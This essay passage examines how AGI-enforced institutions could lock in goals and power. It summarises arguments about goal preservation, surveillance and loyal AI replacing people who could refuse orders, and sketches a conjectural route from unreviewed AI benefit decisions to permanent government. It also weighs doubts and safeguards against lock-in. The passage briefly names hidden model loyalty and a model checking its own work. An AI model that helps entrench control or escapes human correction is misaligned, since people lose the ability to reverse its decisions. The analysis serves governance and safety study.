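MacAskill's account of AGI-enforced institutions draws on earlier work by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that such an institution could pursue the same goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their argument has three main assumptions:

- AGI exists.
- Its developers can align it with the institution's goals, so that it pursues them competently and fails only by accident.
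- The institution wants to stay in control, and no rival can challenge it militarily or economically.

The institution would first have to preserve its goals exactly. It could store them in AI systems that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders, which would leave less doubt about what the goals mean than a written constitution would. It could make copying errors rare by keeping several copies of the data and using the version that most of them share. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. Keeping copies on several continents would protect against local disasters.

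Keeping the AI systems faithful to those goals is harder, because they have to learn about a changing world and learning might change their goals. For an important decision, the institution could start several copies of the original system, brief each one differently and let them discuss the answer. It could also reset its working systems often, test them in simulated crises, and refuse to explore ideas that seemed likely to change the systems' goals.

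Finally, the institution would have to stop outsiders from overthrowing it. It could have a loyal AI system watch every person, but Finnveden and colleagues think it might only need to keep people from building extremely destructive weapons or settling space independently.

They consider the arguments about storing goals and stopping outsiders solid, but are less sure that an AI system's goals would stay fixed. They mainly argue that such an institution could exist, and say much less about whether anyone would build one.

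Their explanation of why past governments fell is the part most relevant to deployment practices. Coups often succeed because soldiers or security officers turn against a government or refuse to defend it. If loyal AI systems defended the government instead, it would no longer depend on people who could refuse. An organisation that delegates to AI without review also removes some people who could refuse, though on a much smaller scale. The people who used to handle the insurer's claims could have objected to an order to reject every burst-pipe claim.

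### From a benefits office to a permanent government

To become permanent, a practice needs only to last until somebody builds an institution that AI can enforce, and to influence what they build. When MacAskill wrote, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77%, on one definition. A practice that lasts twenty years could therefore still be in use when AGI arrives.

Suppose a government benefits agency buys an agent much like the insurer's. One route to permanence would go like this:

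1. **The agency keeps the vendor's default.** The agent decides claims without asking anyone, because it came that way. There is good evidence that companies do this with coding agents, but less about governments.

2. **The offices that could check it close.** Caseworkers move to other jobs and the agency stops training new ones. The evidence is partial, because it comes from hiring at companies that use AI and not from public agencies.

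3. **The people who could reverse the default come to depend on it.** The minister's advisers use agents to estimate what going back would cost, and the courts use them to sort appeals. Suppliers lobby to keep their contracts. This is conjecture, though companies have often defended rules that benefit them.

4. **The practice spreads to the police, the armed forces and elections.** Fewer people are now in a position to refuse an unlawful order. This is also conjecture.

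5. **Somebody gives the AI systems the job of protecting the arrangement.** MacAskill thinks rapid progress would tempt governments to do this, because tools such as widespread surveillance could also protect against new weapons. It would take AGI that reliably does what the government wants, so it is conjecture too.

6. **No rival can upset the result.** One country or alliance dominates the world, or defences become too strong for anyone to attack. This is the most speculative step.

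After the third step, the practice would be badly locked in but still reversible. If the agency needed 5,000 caseworkers and could train 500 a year, replacing the agent would take ten years. Few governments stay in office that long, but a determined one could start the work and its successors could continue it. The fourth and fifth steps, by contrast, reduce people's power to insist on a change, however much they are willing to pay.

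If each of the last four steps has a one-in-five chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about one in 600. Those odds are invented, but they show how quickly a long chain of conjectures becomes unlikely. There are other routes. Somebody who used AI to seize power in a coup could skip the benefits agency, although replacing officials who might have refused to cooperate would make a coup easier.

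Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a route that doesn't require anyone to make the decision in the fifth step. In what they call gradual disempowerment, AI replaces people throughout the economy, culture and government, and institutions slowly stop serving human interests. Petr Jedlička criticises this and similar scenarios in *Why do we need social singularity?*, mainly for treating people as onlookers.

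### Reasons for doubt

People have often mistaken a strong position for a permanent one. The Nazis' "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. In 1941 the American writer James Burnham predicted that a new class of managers would replace capitalism with planned, centralised societies. He also expected Germany to win the war. In *Second Thoughts on James Burnham*, Orwell (1946) blamed such mistakes on power worship, which leads to "the belief that present trends will continue".

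In his August 2025 essay, MacAskill listed Hungary among the countries whose leaders had succeeded in entrenching their power. Eight months later, Péter Magyar's Tisza party ended Viktor Orbán's sixteen years in office, as Visegrad Insight's *Political Economy of Péter Magyar’s Victory* (2026) recounts. Tisza won 55.3% of the vote and 141 seats, or 71% of parliament, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a report for democracy campaigners.

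Orbán's party had rewritten the electoral rules, which give the largest party extra seats, so the rules helped its opponents once they were ahead. By July, Orbán was accusing the new prime minister of creating an "illegitimate authoritarian system" (Mandt, 2026, *Orban accuses Hungarian prime minister of 'illegitimate authoritarian system'*). This example shows how a rule can outlast the advantage expected by the party that wrote it, although MacAskill hadn't said that Orbán's rule was permanent, and it didn't rely on AI enforcement.

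Finnveden and colleagues would reply that past governments fell for reasons that advanced AI could remove. That may be true of coups and invasions. Death from ageing seems to matter less than one might expect. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing.

Hanson (2022), discussing an earlier book by MacAskill in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, notes that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age as people do, but it stops working properly as the systems around it change. Even an AI system that preserved a claims rule perfectly for 200 years would have to decide how to apply it to houses that no longer had pipes.

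Finnveden and colleagues suggest that copies of the original system could settle such questions, or that the institution could halt technological progress so that no new questions arose. Halting progress would be dangerous for any country with rivals, so this part of their argument depends heavily on assuming there are none. Hanson doubts that one power will take over in this way. The only scenario he considers even remotely sufficient is a single AI quickly outgrowing everyone else, and he is sceptical of that.

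Competition could also keep institutions changing. In *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, Nagar and Eaves (2026) expect AI to push countries' institutions further apart, and compare it to the Black Death, which made workers scarce across Europe. Lords in the east held down wages and serfdom grew stronger, while in the west workers gained power and feudalism weakened. If countries deploy AI differently, voters in one can see that another has kept human caseworkers. But Nagar and Eaves also report that the United States and China have over 80% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. This variety among countries might not survive if one of those two got far ahead.

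People may also revolt. Jedlička points out that English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, that rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and that American screenwriters demanded limits on AI in 2023. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause social upheaval before the technology itself does.

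The early machine-breakers resisted, but the machines stayed, so their example gives little reason to expect resistance to succeed. People are also more likely to protest about losing their jobs than about an agency that no longer checks a sample of its decisions. The narrowly passed state policies that lasted a century survived mostly because people stopped paying attention, and the early steps of the route could also go unnoticed.

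Most office practices, such as keeping logs for 30 days, seem too minor to matter, and nobody would use large numbers of AI systems to defend them. A popular protocol might last for a very long time, as the metric system may, but this would do little harm if people could keep improving it. Liability rules could matter more if they protected an AI company that was becoming as powerful as a government, but legislators could still repeal them as long as elections worked.

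### What would change the odds?

The most useful test is whether people could reverse a practice without the AI system's cooperation. The benefits agency passes if it can find the files, identify the staff, work out who is owed money and pay claims for a month with the agent switched off. A regular exercise without the agent would test this directly and keep some caseworkers' skills current.

The risk is higher if the same model does the work, checks it and advises the minister on whether to keep using the model. The same error, or a hidden loyalty to whoever trained the model, could then affect all three tasks. Having a second vendor's model do the checking would help, but less if both vendors had trained their models on similar data. Human auditors with their own access to the records would be a better safeguard.

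A government with enough AI to read everything could use fuller records to identify its opponents. Who can read the records may therefore matter more than how long the agency keeps them.

Early choices could also persist through the models themselves. Jedlička uses the term "foundational imprints" for technical and governance choices that leave durable traces in later models. If a model learned from the agency's past decisions that refusals need no review, and its successors learned from that model's work, the practice could survive a change of software or even of vendor. Nobody has shown that this happens with delegation practices. It would be easier to prevent if developers recorded what each model had learned from earlier ones.

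Which work a government delegates to AI also matters. AI agents at a benefits agency can make serious mistakes for years without threatening people's ability to vote out the government. Agents that command weapons, select people for arrest or count votes could threaten it much sooner, even if they were more accurate. For that work, it is worth keeping people who can refuse an order, even if they are considerably slower.

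International rules could preserve those human roles, but a world regulator strong enough to impose them would also be risky. Hanson warns that central powers created to limit competition between values could themselves make one set of values permanent. If every government had to use one approved system, a mistake in it would affect every country, and no country would be left to show that something else works. A treaty that required every country to keep human control over its weapons, but let each decide how, would carry less of that risk.
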